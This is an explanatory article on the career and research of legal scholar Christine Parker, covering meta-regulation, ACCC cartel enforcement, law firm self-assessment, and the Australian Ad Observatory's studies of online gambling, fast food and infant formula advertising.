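# Christine Parker: a career in regulation, from lawyers and companies to platforms and AI

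## Education, academic posts and honours

Christine Parker is an Australian legal scholar who studies how law can make organisations answer for what they do. Her field is regulation, which means deliberate attempts by the state or others to steer how people and organisations behave. She is a Redmond Barry Distinguished Professor at Melbourne Law School, part of the University of Melbourne. She also leads the university's team in the Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), which spans several Australian universities. Much of the centre's money comes from the Australian Research Council (ARC), the federal agency that awards competitive research grants.

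Parker wrote first about lawyers and then about companies, and has since also worked on food, the treatment of animals, online advertising and artificial intelligence (AI). Most of this work deals with how regulators can check that organisations police themselves. Regulators depend on law firms, manufacturers and banks to do so because these organisations know far more about their own conduct than any inspector can, and write many of the rules their staff follow. Checking is harder with technology companies, since few outsiders can see how their software behaves. *Professor Christine Parker*, her page in the University of Melbourne's online magazine Pursuit, lists an article on overseas casinos that illegally target Australians through Facebook advertisements. Regulators have long dealt with illegal gambling promotion, but automated targeting is a newer problem. Her University of Melbourne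 profile, *Christine Parker*, lists AI and the law among her research interests, alongside lawyers' ethics and business regulation, though her primary interest is still food systems law.

### Degrees and posts

Parker holds honours degrees in arts and in law from the University of Queensland and a doctorate from the Australian National University (ANU), according to her Melbourne Law School staff profile, *Professor Christine Parker*. She received the doctorate in 1997 for her thesis, *Lawyers' justice, lawyers' domination*, on how to regulate the legal profession so that people have better access to justice (Parker, 1997).

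An article she published in March of the same year illustrates her method. Its abstract, reproduced in the grants and publications database Research Link Australia, describes interviews with forty-one lawyers about reforms meant to make the Australian profession more competitive and more accountable. The way reformers introduced a change mattered as much as its merits. Lawyers and their associations responded constructively when reformers reasoned with them, especially if they also saw reform as inevitable, but resisted when reformers denied them a part in regulating themselves.

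Melbourne Law School lists earlier posts at Griffith University, the University of New South Wales (UNSW), ANU and Monash University, but gives no dates. Author notes in her books supply some. Parker was a postdoctoral fellow in a law faculty, apparently at UNSW, when her first book came out in December 1999. Her second, *The Open Corporation* (Parker, 2002), lists her as a senior lecturer in law at Melbourne, and she held the same rank there in 2004. She was an associate professor by the time of a research project that ran at Melbourne from 2006 to 2011.

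Parker then moved to Monash, where she was a professor in the Centre for Regulatory Studies and the law faculty, according to an author note on The Portobello Bookshop's *Adrian Evans*, a page for her co-author on legal ethics. The note mentions a book published at the very end of 2011, so it must have been written after that. She had returned to Melbourne as a professor of law by October 2016, the date of her entry in a directory of animal studies researchers, *Parker, Christine. Professor* (2016). She has also been a visiting fellow in animal law at Harvard, according to Harvard Law School's *Christine Parker*.

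### RegNet and the work with John Braithwaite

Her post at ANU put Parker among the people who developed much of the theory she uses. John and Valerie Braithwaite founded the Regulatory Institutions Network (RegNet) there in 2000, with a development grant from the university. Drahos (2017), in *Regulatory Theory*, recalls that lawyers had by then "turned regulation into a dull topic" by treating it as authoritative rules issued by the state. In practice, regulation already involved more than that. Banks, for instance, had to keep compliance units that met particular standards, which came increasingly from an international committee in Basel. RegNet brought lawyers together with anthropologists, criminologists, psychologists and political scientists to study such arrangements, and it opened its membership to government departments and regulators. By the beginning of 2004 it had more than 40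 academic staff and had raised close to A$32 million. John Braithwaite called its research centres "tents", which the staff would take down and replace as their questions changed. The network is now ANU's School of Regulation and Global Governance, and still uses the name RegNet.

Parker finished her thesis three years before RegNet opened, and her work there dates from the early 2000s. She contributed a chapter to the 2017 book, and Drahos writes that all the contributors either worked at RegNet or had spent significant periods there, but he gives no years for her. The list of reports in Melbourne Law School's *Related Projects* shows that RegNet's Centre for Competition and Consumer Policy published her work from 2003 to 2006. The reports came out of a project on how the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national regulator, enforces competition and consumer law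 and what effect this has. Parker wrote the first with Natalie Stepanenko, and Braithwaite joined them for one of the 2004 reports, on how the ACCC teaches businesses about the law and keeps in touch with them. Parker already had her Melbourne lectureship in these years, so the two affiliations must have overlapped. From 2006 she continued the project at Melbourne with Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen, a political scientist at the University of Aarhus in Denmark, with ARC funding.

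Parker and Braithwaite began writing together before RegNet existed. In *Restorative Justice Is Republican Justice*, Braithwaite and Parker (1999) argued for restorative justice in juvenile cases, an approach in which offenders, victims and others affected meet to repair the harm. They based their argument on republican political theory, which defines freedom as the absence of domination. The title of Parker's thesis also includes the word "domination", there meaning possible domination by lawyers.

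Their best-known joint piece is a survey of the whole field. In *Regulation*, a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of Legal Studies*, Parker and Braithwaite (2003) define regulation very broadly, as "influencing the flow of events", so trade associations, auditors and campaign groups can regulate, just as ministries can. They give a short history of regulation in this sense and consider whether societies regulate more because they have become more preoccupied with risk. They then discuss the "regulatory trilemma" of Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist. Teubner held that a law meant to steer some part of social life can fail in three ways: people ignore it, it damages the activity it was meant to improve, or the law itself loses coherence. Parker and Braithwaite end by discussing the spread of regulation beyond the state and asking whether it leaves room for democratic experiment.

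A year later they applied the idea to law itself. *Regulating Law* (Parker, Scott and colleagues, 2004) collects essays on fourteen areas of the core law curriculum, including torts, property, criminal law and constitutions, and examines each as one means of regulation competing with others. Parker edited the book with Colin Scott, Nicola Lacey and Braithwaite. According to the contents list on the bookseller Kriso's site, Braithwaite and Parker wrote the conclusion.

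### Responsive regulation

Ian Ayres, an American legal scholar, and John Braithwaite gave the first complete account of responsive regulation in a 1992 book of that name. They argued that regulators should begin with persuasion and escalate to penalties when it fails. They drew the options as a pyramid, with advice and discussion at the base, where most cases should end, warnings and fines higher up, and prosecution or the loss of a licence at the top. Regulators should rarely need the most severe penalties, but these have to be available, because a firm that knows the regulator can escalate has a reason to settle early. The regulator should also de-escalate once the firm cooperates, which is why some scholars call the strategy tit-for-tat. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, an article critical of some of its effects, describes it as arguably the most influential model of regulatory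 enforcement of recent years. Part of its appeal is moral, because it tries to change business people's minds as well as their incentives. Parker (2006), in *The 'Compliance' Trap*, observes that the fear of penalties often fails to produce any commitment to the law, because it does not change what business people think about whether the conduct is right or wrong.

Suppose a furniture shop advertises a sofa as "reduced from $2,000" when it has never charged that price. An officer from the regulator phones, explains the law and asks the shop to correct the advertisement. If it does, the matter ends there. If the shop runs the same kind of advertisement the next month, it receives a written warning. The third time, it pays a penalty, and if it still persists, the regulator takes it to court. Real regulators have similar tools. The ACCC's *2026–27 Compliance and Enforcement Policy and Priorities*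 (2026) covers education campaigns, administrative resolution (settling a matter without formal action), infringement notices, court-enforceable undertakings and litigation. A regulator may not use its tools in order, and a serious first offence may go straight to court. Moral appeals do not always work either. Parker argued in 2006 that a regulator without political support for treating an offence as a real wrong falls into what she called the compliance trap.

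### The ADM+S centre

Parker's work on AI has been based at ADM+S since 2020. The centre studies automated decision-making, which is the use of software, including AI, to make or substantially shape decisions such as which advertisement a person sees. Its stated aim, according to UNSW's *Automated Decision-Making and Society*, is to make such decisions "responsible, ethical and inclusive". The staff include computer scientists, lawyers and media scholars. They work in four research programs (People, Data, Machines and Institutions) and focus on health, social services, mobilities, and news and media.

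The federal education minister announced the centre in October 2019 with a budget of A$71.1 million. According to UNSW (2019), the government would contribute A$31.8 million over seven years, and universities and partner organisations would contribute the other A$39.3 million in money and in-kind support. The partners included Google Australia, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, the Australian Red Cross and Volvo. The ARC grant runs from August 2020 to August 2027, so the centre is now in its last funded year. The centre did not formally launch until December 2021. Dela Cruz (2021), in *Australian Research Council officially launches the ARC Centre of Excellence*, names Julian Thomas and Jean Burgess as its leaders and RMIT University in Melbourne as its host, with teams, or "nodes", at eight other universities.

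Parker is one of the centre's chief investigators, the senior researchers responsible for its work, and leads its University of Melbourne node. Her projects there include the Australian Ad Observatory, for which volunteers donate the advertisements Facebook shows them, and studies of how AI affects animals and the environment.

### Honours and offices

The Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia made Parker a fellow in 2020, according to the University of Melbourne's *Prof Christine Parker*. In 2026 the university gave her the title of Redmond Barry Distinguished Professor, which is among its highest academic honours and commemorates its founder, Sir Redmond Barry. ADM+S (2026) announced the award on 14 August and noted that six Melbourne professors received the title that year.

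She belongs to the Australian Research Council's College of Experts, a group of academics who help assess grant applications. At Melbourne Law School she has served as Associate Dean (Research) and pioneered the teaching of animal law and of food law and policy. She sits on the governing bodies of the International Association of Legal Ethics and the Australian Animal Law Teachers and Researchers Association.

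ADM+S credits her with five books, more than 100 journal articles and almost 7,000 citations on Google Scholar, and with supervising 20 doctoral students to completion. It also says she has secured more than A$33 million in competitive research funding. But the federal grant for ADM+S alone is A$31.8 million, and researchers at nine universities share it. The seven other ARC grants that Research Link Australia lists under her name total about A$3.1 million, which is closer to the scale of her own projects.

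### Main books

Some author notes give wrong or inconsistent years for these books. One lists *Just Lawyers* as 1997, the year of the thesis, and *Explaining Compliance* as 2012. The dates below are first publication dates.

- *Just Lawyers* (Oxford University Press, December 1999): a model for regulating and organising lawyers around access to justice.
- *The Open Corporation* (Cambridge University Press, July 2002): on when companies' self-regulation, the rules they set and enforce for their own conduct, is likely to work.
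- *Regulating Law* (Oxford University Press, May 2004), edited with Scott, Lacey and Braithwaite: the main branches of law considered as forms of regulation.
- *Inside Lawyers' Ethics* (Cambridge University Press, February 2007; third edition 2018), with Adrian Evans: a textbook built on real ethical scandals and dilemmas in Australian practice.
- *Explaining Compliance* (Edward Elgar, November 2011), edited with Nielsen: empirical research on why businesses do or do not obey the law.

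## How law can make self-regulation work

### Lawyers who govern themselves

In her first book, *Just Lawyers*, Parker returned to the subject of her thesis, access to justice. People with grievances go to court, use informal justice such as mediation and complaint schemes, and join social movements that press claims the law does not yet recognise. Parker wants each of the three to check the others, since any of them can fail people. For example, a tenant needs to be able to go to court if a mediator pushes them towards a poor settlement. If the courts ignore tenants in general, tenants may have to organise before anything changes.

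The traditional case for letting lawyers govern themselves is that only lawyers know enough law to set the standards, and that they must be independent of government to defend people against it. In *Regulation of the Ethics of Australian Legal Practice*, a 2002 article that revisits the book, Parker responds by examining how professional discipline worked in practice. Practising lawyers dominated the tribunals. Most clients who complained cited delay, incompetence, overcharging or discourtesy, but disciplinary authorities did not investigate such complaints until shortly before she wrote. They mainly punished dishonesty and the misuse of clients' money, and acted on poor work only if it was grossly negligent. They very rarely disciplined lawyers for serving a client at the public's expense, for instance by bringing frivolous claims.

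Discipline of this kind also treats misconduct as the failing of one bad individual. Parker mentions a commercial law firm that helped a tobacco company destroy documents that might have been evidence against the company. Striking one solicitor off the roll would do little to change how such a firm supervises its work. Her textbook with Evans, *Inside Lawyers' Ethics*, covers the individual lawyer's side of the problem and asks students to weigh the traditional ideal of the partisan advocate against other ideas of what a good lawyer owes to clients and the public.

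### The open corporation

In *The Open Corporation* Parker turned to self-regulation by companies, in areas such as consumer protection, sexual harassment and pollution. She considered only duties that regulation already imposes, so she did not have to settle everything a company might owe society.

For self-regulation to work, a company first has to commit itself to the duty. Parker thought companies do this for more than financial reasons, whereas law-and-economics scholars often assume that they do it only if obeying pays. On that assumption, a company will break the law if the breach would earn $1 million and carries a one-in-ten chance of a $5 million penalty, because the expected cost is only $500,000. But companies also want to look legitimate and avoid bad publicity, and some of their managers care about doing right for its own sake. Some lawful practices become so normal that nobody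 considers the alternative. Still, Parker did not rely on good people alone, because a company's habits and priorities can override the consciences of those who work there.

Commitment to compliance achieves little unless a company also has specialists who understand the law and have enough authority to set priorities, receive complaints and report on performance. Compliance then has to become routine. According to Parker's criteria, as restated in *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?* (Parker and Nielsen, 2006), compliance should be part of everybody's job description, and staff should be able to take a problem to the top without going through their line manager. The board should have compliance on its agenda. Managers should discipline misconduct promptly and reward good performance, and the company should regularly evaluate whether the whole system works.

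The last element, a say for outsiders, gives the book its title. Parker drew on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who considers a decision legitimate if the people it affects can contest it afterwards in a forum acceptable to all of them. She wanted customers, employees and neighbours to be able to contest a company's decisions, but did not propose that they elect its managers. Under her proposal, companies above a certain size would have to adopt "access to justice plans", which would give people with legitimate complaints real rights against the company. They would also have to disclose how they manage their duties and with what results.

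Parker uses the term meta-regulation for law and outside scrutiny that require, check and correct an organisation's self-regulation. *Meta-regulation*, the ninth chapter of Parker (2002), describes a "triple loop". A company runs its own controls and evaluates them, and the law adds a further loop by requiring it to report the evaluation. Regulators can then judge whether the rules are achieving their purpose, such as safer workplaces or more competitive markets, and change their approach if they are not. A meta-regulator checks whether a company broke a rule, as an ordinary inspector would, but also asks why the company's own system failed to catch the breach.

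### One programme, from breach to outside review

The Queensland fire protection cartel shows how a compliance programme can fail. For 15 years, firms that installed sprinklers and alarms fixed prices, raising them by 5 to 15 per cent. According to agreed court statements that Parker and Nielsen quote, two subsidiaries of the conglomerate Tyco had manuals on competition law but no active training before mid-1995. Late that year the company's lawyer trained the Brisbane managers. One manager who belonged to the cartel did not attend, and continued to go to its meetings until May 1997. The managers who did attend never told the lawyer about their part in the cartel.

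Suppose the ACCC catches a company like this and settles the case on condition that the company builds a proper programme. The requirements below follow the guidance the ACCC gave large businesses in the mid-2000s.

1. The company makes a director or senior manager responsible for compliance.
2. That officer assesses where a breach is most likely. Here the answer would be the staff who prepare bids and meet competitors.
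3. The company adopts a policy that obliges staff to report concerns and protects those who do. It also warns that the company will discipline anyone knowingly involved in a breach and will not cover their penalties.
4. Everyone in a risky job receives regular, practical training, starting at induction. After the Tyco case, a sensible officer would also keep an attendance list.
5. The company sets up a system for handling complaints, and the officer reports regularly to the board.
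6. An independent reviewer, whom the company pays, assesses the programme and reports to the company and the ACCC.

The regulator carries out the sixth step. If reviews from several companies show that bidding staff keep missing the training, the ACCC can change what it requires of the next company. This step was weak in practice. Parker found that the ACCC checked such reviews inconsistently and often superficially, and gave reviewers too little guidance. The ACCC then reformed its procedures.

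### What large businesses had in place

Parker and Nielsen wanted to know how many companies had systems of this kind. In 2004 and 2005 they sent a questionnaire to 2,321 of Australia's largest businesses and received 999 replies, a response rate of 43 per cent. Each reply took an average of 29 telephone calls to obtain. The questionnaire included 21 yes-or-no questions about specific parts of a compliance system, which they sorted into four groups.

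| Group | Average share in place | Most common element | Least common element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints handling | 57% | Defined system for customer complaints (91%) | Hotline for complaints about compliance (13%) |
| Communication and training | 31% | Written compliance policy (45%) | Computer-based training (17%) |
| Management accountability and whistleblowing | 30% | Written policy protecting whistleblowers (43%) | Systematic outside audits for breaches (17%) |
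| Performance measurement and discipline | 13% | Compliance indicators in the corporate plan (20%) | Staff disciplined for a breach in the past five years (12%) |

About three quarters of the businesses had half the elements or fewer, and only 6.3 per cent had more than three quarters of them. Parker and Nielsen called the general picture "partial, symbolic and half-hearted". Businesses had adopted what they needed to handle customer complaints, but much less of what might uncover a cartel, whose members have no reason to complain.

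Businesses that the ACCC had investigated in the previous six years had more of the last three groups in place, even after the analysis allowed for size and industry. An order or agreement to install a system made a further difference only to measurement and discipline, the least common group. Businesses whose managers approved of the law's aims did not consistently have better systems.

These results fit Parker's view that companies need outside pressure. So do the interviews with lawyers that preceded the survey, in which several said that clients improved their programmes only after trouble with the ACCC. But the survey recorded each business at only one point in time, so it cannot show what a business's system was like before an investigation. It also relied on businesses' descriptions of themselves. Only 20.2 per cent of those that ACCC annual reports listed as past targets of enforcement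 replied, less than half the general rate, and those that did may have had better things to report.

### The compliance trap

Enforcement can push companies to build better systems, but simply enforcing more can go wrong. Parker explained why in a study of ACCC cartel cases, mostly from 1997 to 2003. The evidence came from 83 interviews: 37 with current and former ACCC staff, 21 with specialist lawyers and other advisers, and 25 with people in the affected businesses and industries. Parker concentrated on four cases, which involved road freight, concrete, electrical transformers and fire protection.

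The ACCC could not rely on fines to deter cartels. The transformer cartel's estimated profits were more than twice its penalties, and the fire protection cartel's were more than 50 times its penalties. Fines large enough to deter would have ruined some of the smaller firms, a problem scholars call the deterrence trap. The ACCC responded by adding other pressures, including long investigations, action against individual managers, and publicity that presented cartels as morally wrong. In the freight case, it opened negotiations with the transport company TNT at A$23 million and settled for A$6 million in one afternoon. A company insider told Parker that weekly newspaper stories may have been a bigger reason to settle than the legal costs.

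This led most companies to settle, but they did not accept the moral message. TNT announced that it had settled for commercial reasons and admitted no guilt. The managing director of a transformer manufacturer, who had cooperated from the first day, told Parker that he had knowingly broken the law to keep jobs in Australia after his workforce fell from 350 to 190. He then read press reports in which the ACCC's chair, Allan Fels, described the cartel as a secret conspiracy against everyone who paid for electricity. Business leaders called the ACCC unfair and lobbied ministers against it, and the government reappointed Fels for less than the usual five years.

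The regulator is therefore caught in a compliance trap. If it keeps up the moral message without political support, it provokes resentment and puts its own position at risk, but if it drops the message, businesses treat fines as just another cost. Parker concluded that only political support for the law itself, not better regulatory technique, can resolve the conflict.

Parker chose cases that people on both sides considered successes, so the problems she found probably occur elsewhere too. But she studied only four cases, all under one regulator. The interviews show how resentment arose, but without a comparison group, Parker could not measure how much the ACCC's methods raised or lowered compliance.

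In *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen (2011) used the 999 questionnaires again to give a partial answer. They divided the businesses into those that saw the ACCC as threatening, those that saw it as unthreatening, and a minority that saw it as both strong and fair. That minority had better attitudes to compliance and managed it better. The theory of responsive regulation predicts this result, although firms with good programmes may also have had easier dealings with the regulator. Parker and Nielsen thought a firm's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the ACCC.

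Australia's parliament later gave the regulator a heavier penalty by making cartel conduct a crime punishable by jail in July 2009. Parker (2012) observed that the official justification was economic and did not come from moral outrage. She had wanted criminal penalties chiefly for their moral message, so the reform supplied only part of what she thought was missing. *The War on Cartels and the Social Meaning of Deterrence* (Parker 2013) uses a survey of business people and interviews with 25 cartel participants to question whether people in business know the law and weigh the risk of jail as the policy assumes. Her collection with Nielsen, *Explaining Compliance*, gathers research on the same issue.

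### Law firms that assess themselves

New South Wales tried a gentler method with lawyers. In 2001 it became the first jurisdiction in the world to lift all restrictions on how law firms organise themselves, which let firms become ordinary companies with outside shareholders. In return, an incorporated firm had to maintain "appropriate management systems" for meeting its professional duties. Parliament did not define the phrase. *Adopting Law Firm Management Systems to Survive and Thrive* (Fortney and Gordon, 2012) describes how the state's legal services commissioner, Steve Mark, worked out a meaning with lawyers, insurers and educators. They agreed on ten areas that commonly led to complaints, among them negligence, delay, billing, conflicts of interest and the handling of clients' money.

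After a firm incorporates, the commissioner's office sends one of the firm's lawyer-directors a form to rate the firm in each area. If the director reports that the firm complies, the office takes no further action. Otherwise it gives advice and follows up. The office can also audit any firm, which gives directors a reason to answer honestly.

In *Regulating Law Firm Ethics Management*, Parker, Gordon and Mark (2010) used the office's data to test whether this reduced complaints, and found a large and statistically significant drop after firms had assessed themselves. Other accounts differ on the size of the drop. Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, gives a decrease of about one third, whereas Lawyers Weekly reports a claim that firms can cut complaints by around two thirds if they build ethics into their management. The discrepancy may come from confusing a fall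 to one third with a fall by one third.

But the ratings firms gave their own systems made no difference to complaints. Perhaps the ratings were unreliable, or perhaps the self-assessment helped because it made directors think about their firms for the first time in years, whatever systems they had. Fortney and Gordon's later survey somewhat supports the second explanation, since most of the directors who replied called the assessment a learning exercise that helped them serve clients better.

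A before-and-after comparison is better evidence of cause than a single survey because it compares each firm with itself. But it cannot separate the effect of the form from the effects of everything else that changed when a firm incorporated. The firms that assessed themselves were not chosen at random, and complaints are an imperfect measure of misconduct, since many clients cannot tell when a lawyer has served them badly. Two of the three researchers also worked for the regulator whose scheme they were testing. *Evaluating the Next Generation of Law Firm* reports that most incorporated practices are sole practitioners or very small firms, so the results may not apply to big commercial firms.

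### The paperwork objection

Critics of meta-regulation say that companies will produce policies, manuals and reports while avoiding the real conflict between profit and duty. Peta Spender, a company law scholar at ANU, made an early version of this criticism in a 2002 review of Parker's book for the *UNSW Law Journal*. She recommended the book but called two of its proposals "a little dangerous". Under the first, judges reviewing a company's access to justice plan would mainly check its procedures and send failures back for the company to fix. If a worker claimed that her employer had dismissed her for reporting a safety risk, the court could order a fairer internal hearing but would not decide whether the dismissal was wrong. The second proposal would keep a company's evaluations of its own compliance out of litigation. This encourages candour, since few companies will look hard for evidence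 that a plaintiff can use against them, but it also hides that evidence from people the company has harmed. Spender thought both proposals weakened the contestation on which Parker's model depends.

Later critics doubted that regulators could tell a real system from a sham. Kimberly Krawiec, an American law professor, wrote in 2003 of "cosmetic compliance". Donald Langevoort, also an American law professor, argued that a checklist rewards firms for buying visible but weak off-the-shelf procedures, while a proper inquiry into a firm's culture would be expensive and hard to defend in court. The Australian survey gives these critics considerable support, as the cheap and visible elements were far more common than the demanding ones.

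Parker and Nielsen conceded much of this but thought that courts could detect a sham after a breach. They cited a case against the mortgage lender Wizard over a misleading advertisement. Wizard's executives said they had tightened its compliance programme, but cross-examination revealed that the new legal check on television advertisements was supposed to have existed all along. Wizard never produced the written programme. Judging a system before anything has gone wrong is much harder, as Parker and Nielsen admitted, and a meta-regulator has to do this most of the time.

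Parker gave her main reply in a 2007 book chapter, which Professional Standards Councils' *Meta-regulation* summarises. She argued that a law does not meet her criteria for meta-regulation if it lets companies avoid the conflict between self-interest and social values. To qualify, a law must recognise the substantive as well as the procedural rights of customers, employees, local communities and others a company affects. She said that partial examples of such law already existed, but that it might have little to do with most of what businesses and governments then called corporate social responsibility.

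The reply answers Spender's first point well. If the dismissed worker has a substantive right, someone outside the company must be able to decide whether her employer violated it, and a tidy complaints procedure will not be enough. The reply is weaker against the broader objection because it protects the theory partly by definition. It excludes every law that produces only paperwork, which leaves open the critics' question of how often legislatures and regulators do better. Parker's own research suggests that they often do not. Most large businesses had incomplete systems, and the ACCC met fierce resistance when it forced the conflict into the open. Her best counterexample is the law firms, where complaints fell, but the quality of the firms' systems, as they rated it themselves, did not explain the improvement.

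## Making automated advertising visible and accountable

Parker's studies of companies and law firms relied on questionnaires, interviews, court documents and complaint records. A regulator would learn little about social media advertising from such material, because nobody outside a platform sees more than a fraction of its ads.

### Why online advertisements are hard to check

If a casino advertises illegally in a newspaper, any reader can cut out the page and send it to the regulator. On Facebook, the same advertisement appears in one person's feed and usually vanishes once they scroll past. In *Addressing the Accountability Gap*, Parker, Albarrán-Torres and colleagues (2023) call such advertising "dark", both for this reason and because the platform does not disclose how it chooses an audience. Machine-learning software chooses the audience using data about users and the performance of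 earlier advertisements. Even the platform may find it hard to explain a particular choice.

Choosing who sees an advertisement may itself cause some of the harm. Software that favours advertisements people click on could learn to send betting offers to people who cannot stop betting, perhaps just before a big match. Parker and her colleagues raise this as a question for research, and their gambling study does not answer it.

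Meta, which owns Facebook, and Google both publish libraries of advertisements. Apart from political advertisements, most entries stay up only briefly, and the libraries do not show how advertisers targeted them, what they cost or how many people they reached. Even a complete archive would be of limited use if it did not record who received each advertisement. Sending a recovering gambler fifty betting advertisements in a month would be a serious matter, for example, but looking at any one of them would not reveal the problem. Outsiders need to be able to follow what a platform's automated systems do over time and across users, which researchers call observability.

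### How the Australian Ad Observatory works

ADM+S launched the Australian Ad Observatory in October 2021, building on earlier projects by ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and New York University. The researchers recruit adult volunteers from the Australian public. Volunteers fill in a short survey, which includes their age and gender, and then install a browser plugin on their computer. As a volunteer scrolls through Facebook, the plugin copies the text and images or video of each item marked "sponsored" and records the time. It also records Facebook's explanation of why the volunteer is seeing the advertisement. It does not collect friends' posts or personal information from the volunteer's computer or profile.

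Volunteers can look through their own advertisements on a personal dashboard. Approved researchers see the whole collection, with an anonymous identifier linking each advertisement to the volunteer's survey answers. They search it for words such as brand names, discard irrelevant results by hand, and sort (or "code") the rest by features such as product or theme.

Northcott, Sievert and colleagues (2025) report in *Unhealthy food advertising on social media* that the collection covers more than 1,900 volunteers, 328,000 different advertisements and 737,000 observations. An observation is one display of an advertisement to one person, so an advertisement shown twice to each of three people counts as six observations.

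But the volunteers are not a random sample of Australians. Compared with Facebook's Australian audience, they include too few women under 45 and too many men over 55. The original plugin covers only Facebook in a desktop browser, while many young people mainly use phones and other platforms. It also does not record whether a volunteer paused on or clicked an advertisement. A newer phase deals with some of these limits. Stirling, Parker and Angus (2026) report in *Australia may ban infant formula advertising* that about 300 people have used a phone app since 2025 to share advertisements from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.

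### A banned casino on Facebook

Australia's Interactive Gambling Act 2001 bans companies from offering online casino games for money to people in Australia, or advertising them there. Fines can reach A$10.3 million a day. To find out whether such advertising still reached Australians, Parker and her colleagues, who included an ABC News journalist, searched the Observatory for words like "casino", "slots" and "pokie", the Australian term for a slot machine. They traced the company behind each result and checked it against the list of blocked gambling sites kept by the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which enforces the Act.

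They found four advertisements for BitStarz, an offshore casino that accepts cryptocurrency and Australian dollars. Facebook had shown them to at least four people in July and August 2022, and gave the recipients' location in Australia as a reason. The images included Australian flags, which online casinos often use to suggest official approval. In 2021, the ACMA had already formally warned BitStarz and put its address and seven near-copies on the blocked list. It had also issued 48 formal warnings to the parent company, Dama N.V., which is registered in Curaçao.

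The Observatory captured four advertisements that prove a banned casino could reach Australians through Facebook. It recorded only what its volunteers happened to receive, so the advertisements cannot show how often this occurred.

The ACMA's most effective tool is to ask internet providers to block a gambling site. Anyone in Australia who tries to open the site gets a page explaining the block. About half of the gambling services leave the Australian market at that point. Most of the others set up copies at new addresses, which the ACMA has to find and block. But the ACMA had no power to ask Facebook to block an advertisement for the same gambling site.

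It also could not easily hold Facebook liable for publishing one. Under the Act, a website publishes in Australia only if most of its users are likely to be physically there. A news site with 100,000 readers, 80,000 of them in Australia, meets this test. Facebook probably does not, because Australians would be a small minority of its users worldwide even if all of them used it. An advertisement could therefore be illegal for the news site to publish but lawful for Facebook, even when Facebook aimed it at Australians. This is uncertain because a court might treat Facebook as several regional websites, and the ACMA has said only that the test "potentially" excludes sites with a global audience.

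Meta told the ABC that gambling advertisers must follow local law and get its authorisation before advertising, and confirmed that it had authorised this advertiser. Parker and colleagues considered this a failure of Meta's own policy. The name BitStarz was prominent in the images and text, so Meta could have checked it against the ACMA's public list. Meta does not disclose how it checks advertisers' evidence, and its policy does not require it to approve each advertisement. In the terms of Parker's earlier work, this is self-regulation without meta-regulation, because nobody outside the company can check whether it follows its own rule.

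### Making platforms liable

Platform companies have long argued that they are a "mere conduit" for other people's content and should not be responsible for it. Parker and her colleagues reply that a company that sells tools for choosing an audience does more than carry messages. They would make a platform liable if it publishes an illegal advertisement aimed at people in a particular country and could have known and controlled who would receive it. It would no longer matter where the platform's other users live.

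Parker and her colleagues would also require platforms to remove illegal advertisements promptly once they know about them, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does. A notice from the ACMA would then oblige Facebook to take down a BitStarz advertisement. But someone has to find the advertisement first, so they also want Australia to copy the European requirement that very large platforms keep a library of all their advertisements, with full information about targeting. They concede that these libraries will become harder to use as software produces many variants of each advertisement for ever smaller audiences.

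Existing consumer law may offer another way to hold platforms accountable, because a platform that claims to screen gambling advertisers but does not do so properly may have misled the public. When Parker and her colleagues wrote, the ACCC was making a similar argument against Meta in a case about cryptocurrency scams that used celebrities' images.

### Fast food and young men

Fast food companies may lawfully advertise online, so Northcott and colleagues, with Parker as senior author, studied who received such advertisements and how brands tried to appeal to them. They searched donations from December 2021 to December 2022 for 79 leading food brands and delivery services. They found 1,703 advertisements from 141 advertisers, which 367 people had received 5,995 times. Fast food made up half of these observations, and KFC and McDonald's alone made up a quarter. Most participants, 71 per cent,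 received no unhealthy food advertisements.

| Group | Share of all advertisement observations | Share of unhealthy food observations |
|---|---|---|
| Men of all ages | 65% | 79% |
| Everyone aged 18–24 | 7% | 19% |
| Men aged 18–24 | 5% | 16% |

These totals can mislead, because some people donated far more advertisements than others. One young man, whom the researchers call Jimmy, received 201 unhealthy food advertisements in about three months, roughly a fifth of the total for men his age. The researchers therefore calculated what share of each person's advertisements was for unhealthy food. The median for men aged 18 to 24 was only 2.8 per cent, but it was higher than for any other age and gender group, so a few heavy users do not explain the whole pattern. Advertisements can come in bursts. Jimmy received seven in about five minutes in one session, which the researchers picked because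 it had the largest number.

Northcott and colleagues suggest that either the advertisers or Facebook's algorithms are targeting young people and men, but they cannot tell which from their data. A burger chain might ask Facebook to show its ads to young men, or it might ask for everyone and leave the software to discover that young men click most often. A rule about what advertisers may request would not affect the second case. Because the participants were volunteers, the findings support only the claim that the young men in the study received more of this advertising than the other participants. The researchers acknowledge that they would need a probability sample, in which each person has a known chance of selection, to say whether the same is true of Australians on Facebook generally.

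They also examined the content of 550 advertisements from KFC, McDonald's, Cadbury and 7-Eleven. Some featured cartoon characters or rewards in video games, and many used sport. One McDonald's advertisement showed no food and used the golden arches to trace the path of a bouncing football, so a ban that covered only pictures of unhealthy products would not affect it.

Northcott and colleagues therefore want a ban on online advertising by brands associated with unhealthy food, whatever the advertisement shows. The ban would also cover supermarkets, delivery companies and sports clubs that promote those brands, and would protect adults as well as children. It would stop a burger chain from advertising even its healthier meals, but the researchers cite an earlier experiment in which television advertisements for such meals made children like fast food more and did not lead them to choose healthier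 food.

The case for protecting adults is weaker. The study did not measure what anyone ate, and much of the research it cites on the effects of food marketing concerns children. It also recruited no one under 18, so its evidence on children comes from the style of the advertisements and from other research.

### Infant formula and the right to a healthy online environment

*Summary of Infant and Toddler Formula Ads* (Parker, Luong and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than a quarter of participants aged 16 to 44 received advertisements for infant or toddler formula during the Observatory's 2025 collection. Until February 2025, Australian formula brands had a voluntary agreement not to advertise products for babies up to 12 months old. Stirling and colleagues examined 158 formula advertisements from 2022 and 2025 to see how companies promoted their products around this agreement and after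 it ended.

The agreement did not cover toddler milk, which is for children aged one to three. Many of the advertisements showed toddlers so young that a parent could mistake them for babies, and one openly promoted formula for the first year. Others promised better sleep or "a moment of calm". A company that broke the agreement faced only publication of the breach on the health department's website, which the ACCC did not consider a meaningful penalty. Parker had argued since *The Open Corporation* that self-regulation needs effective outside pressure, and this agreement had very little. Not all 158 advertisements were breaches, since most of the tactics were within the rules and some of the advertisements probably appeared after the rules had lapsed.

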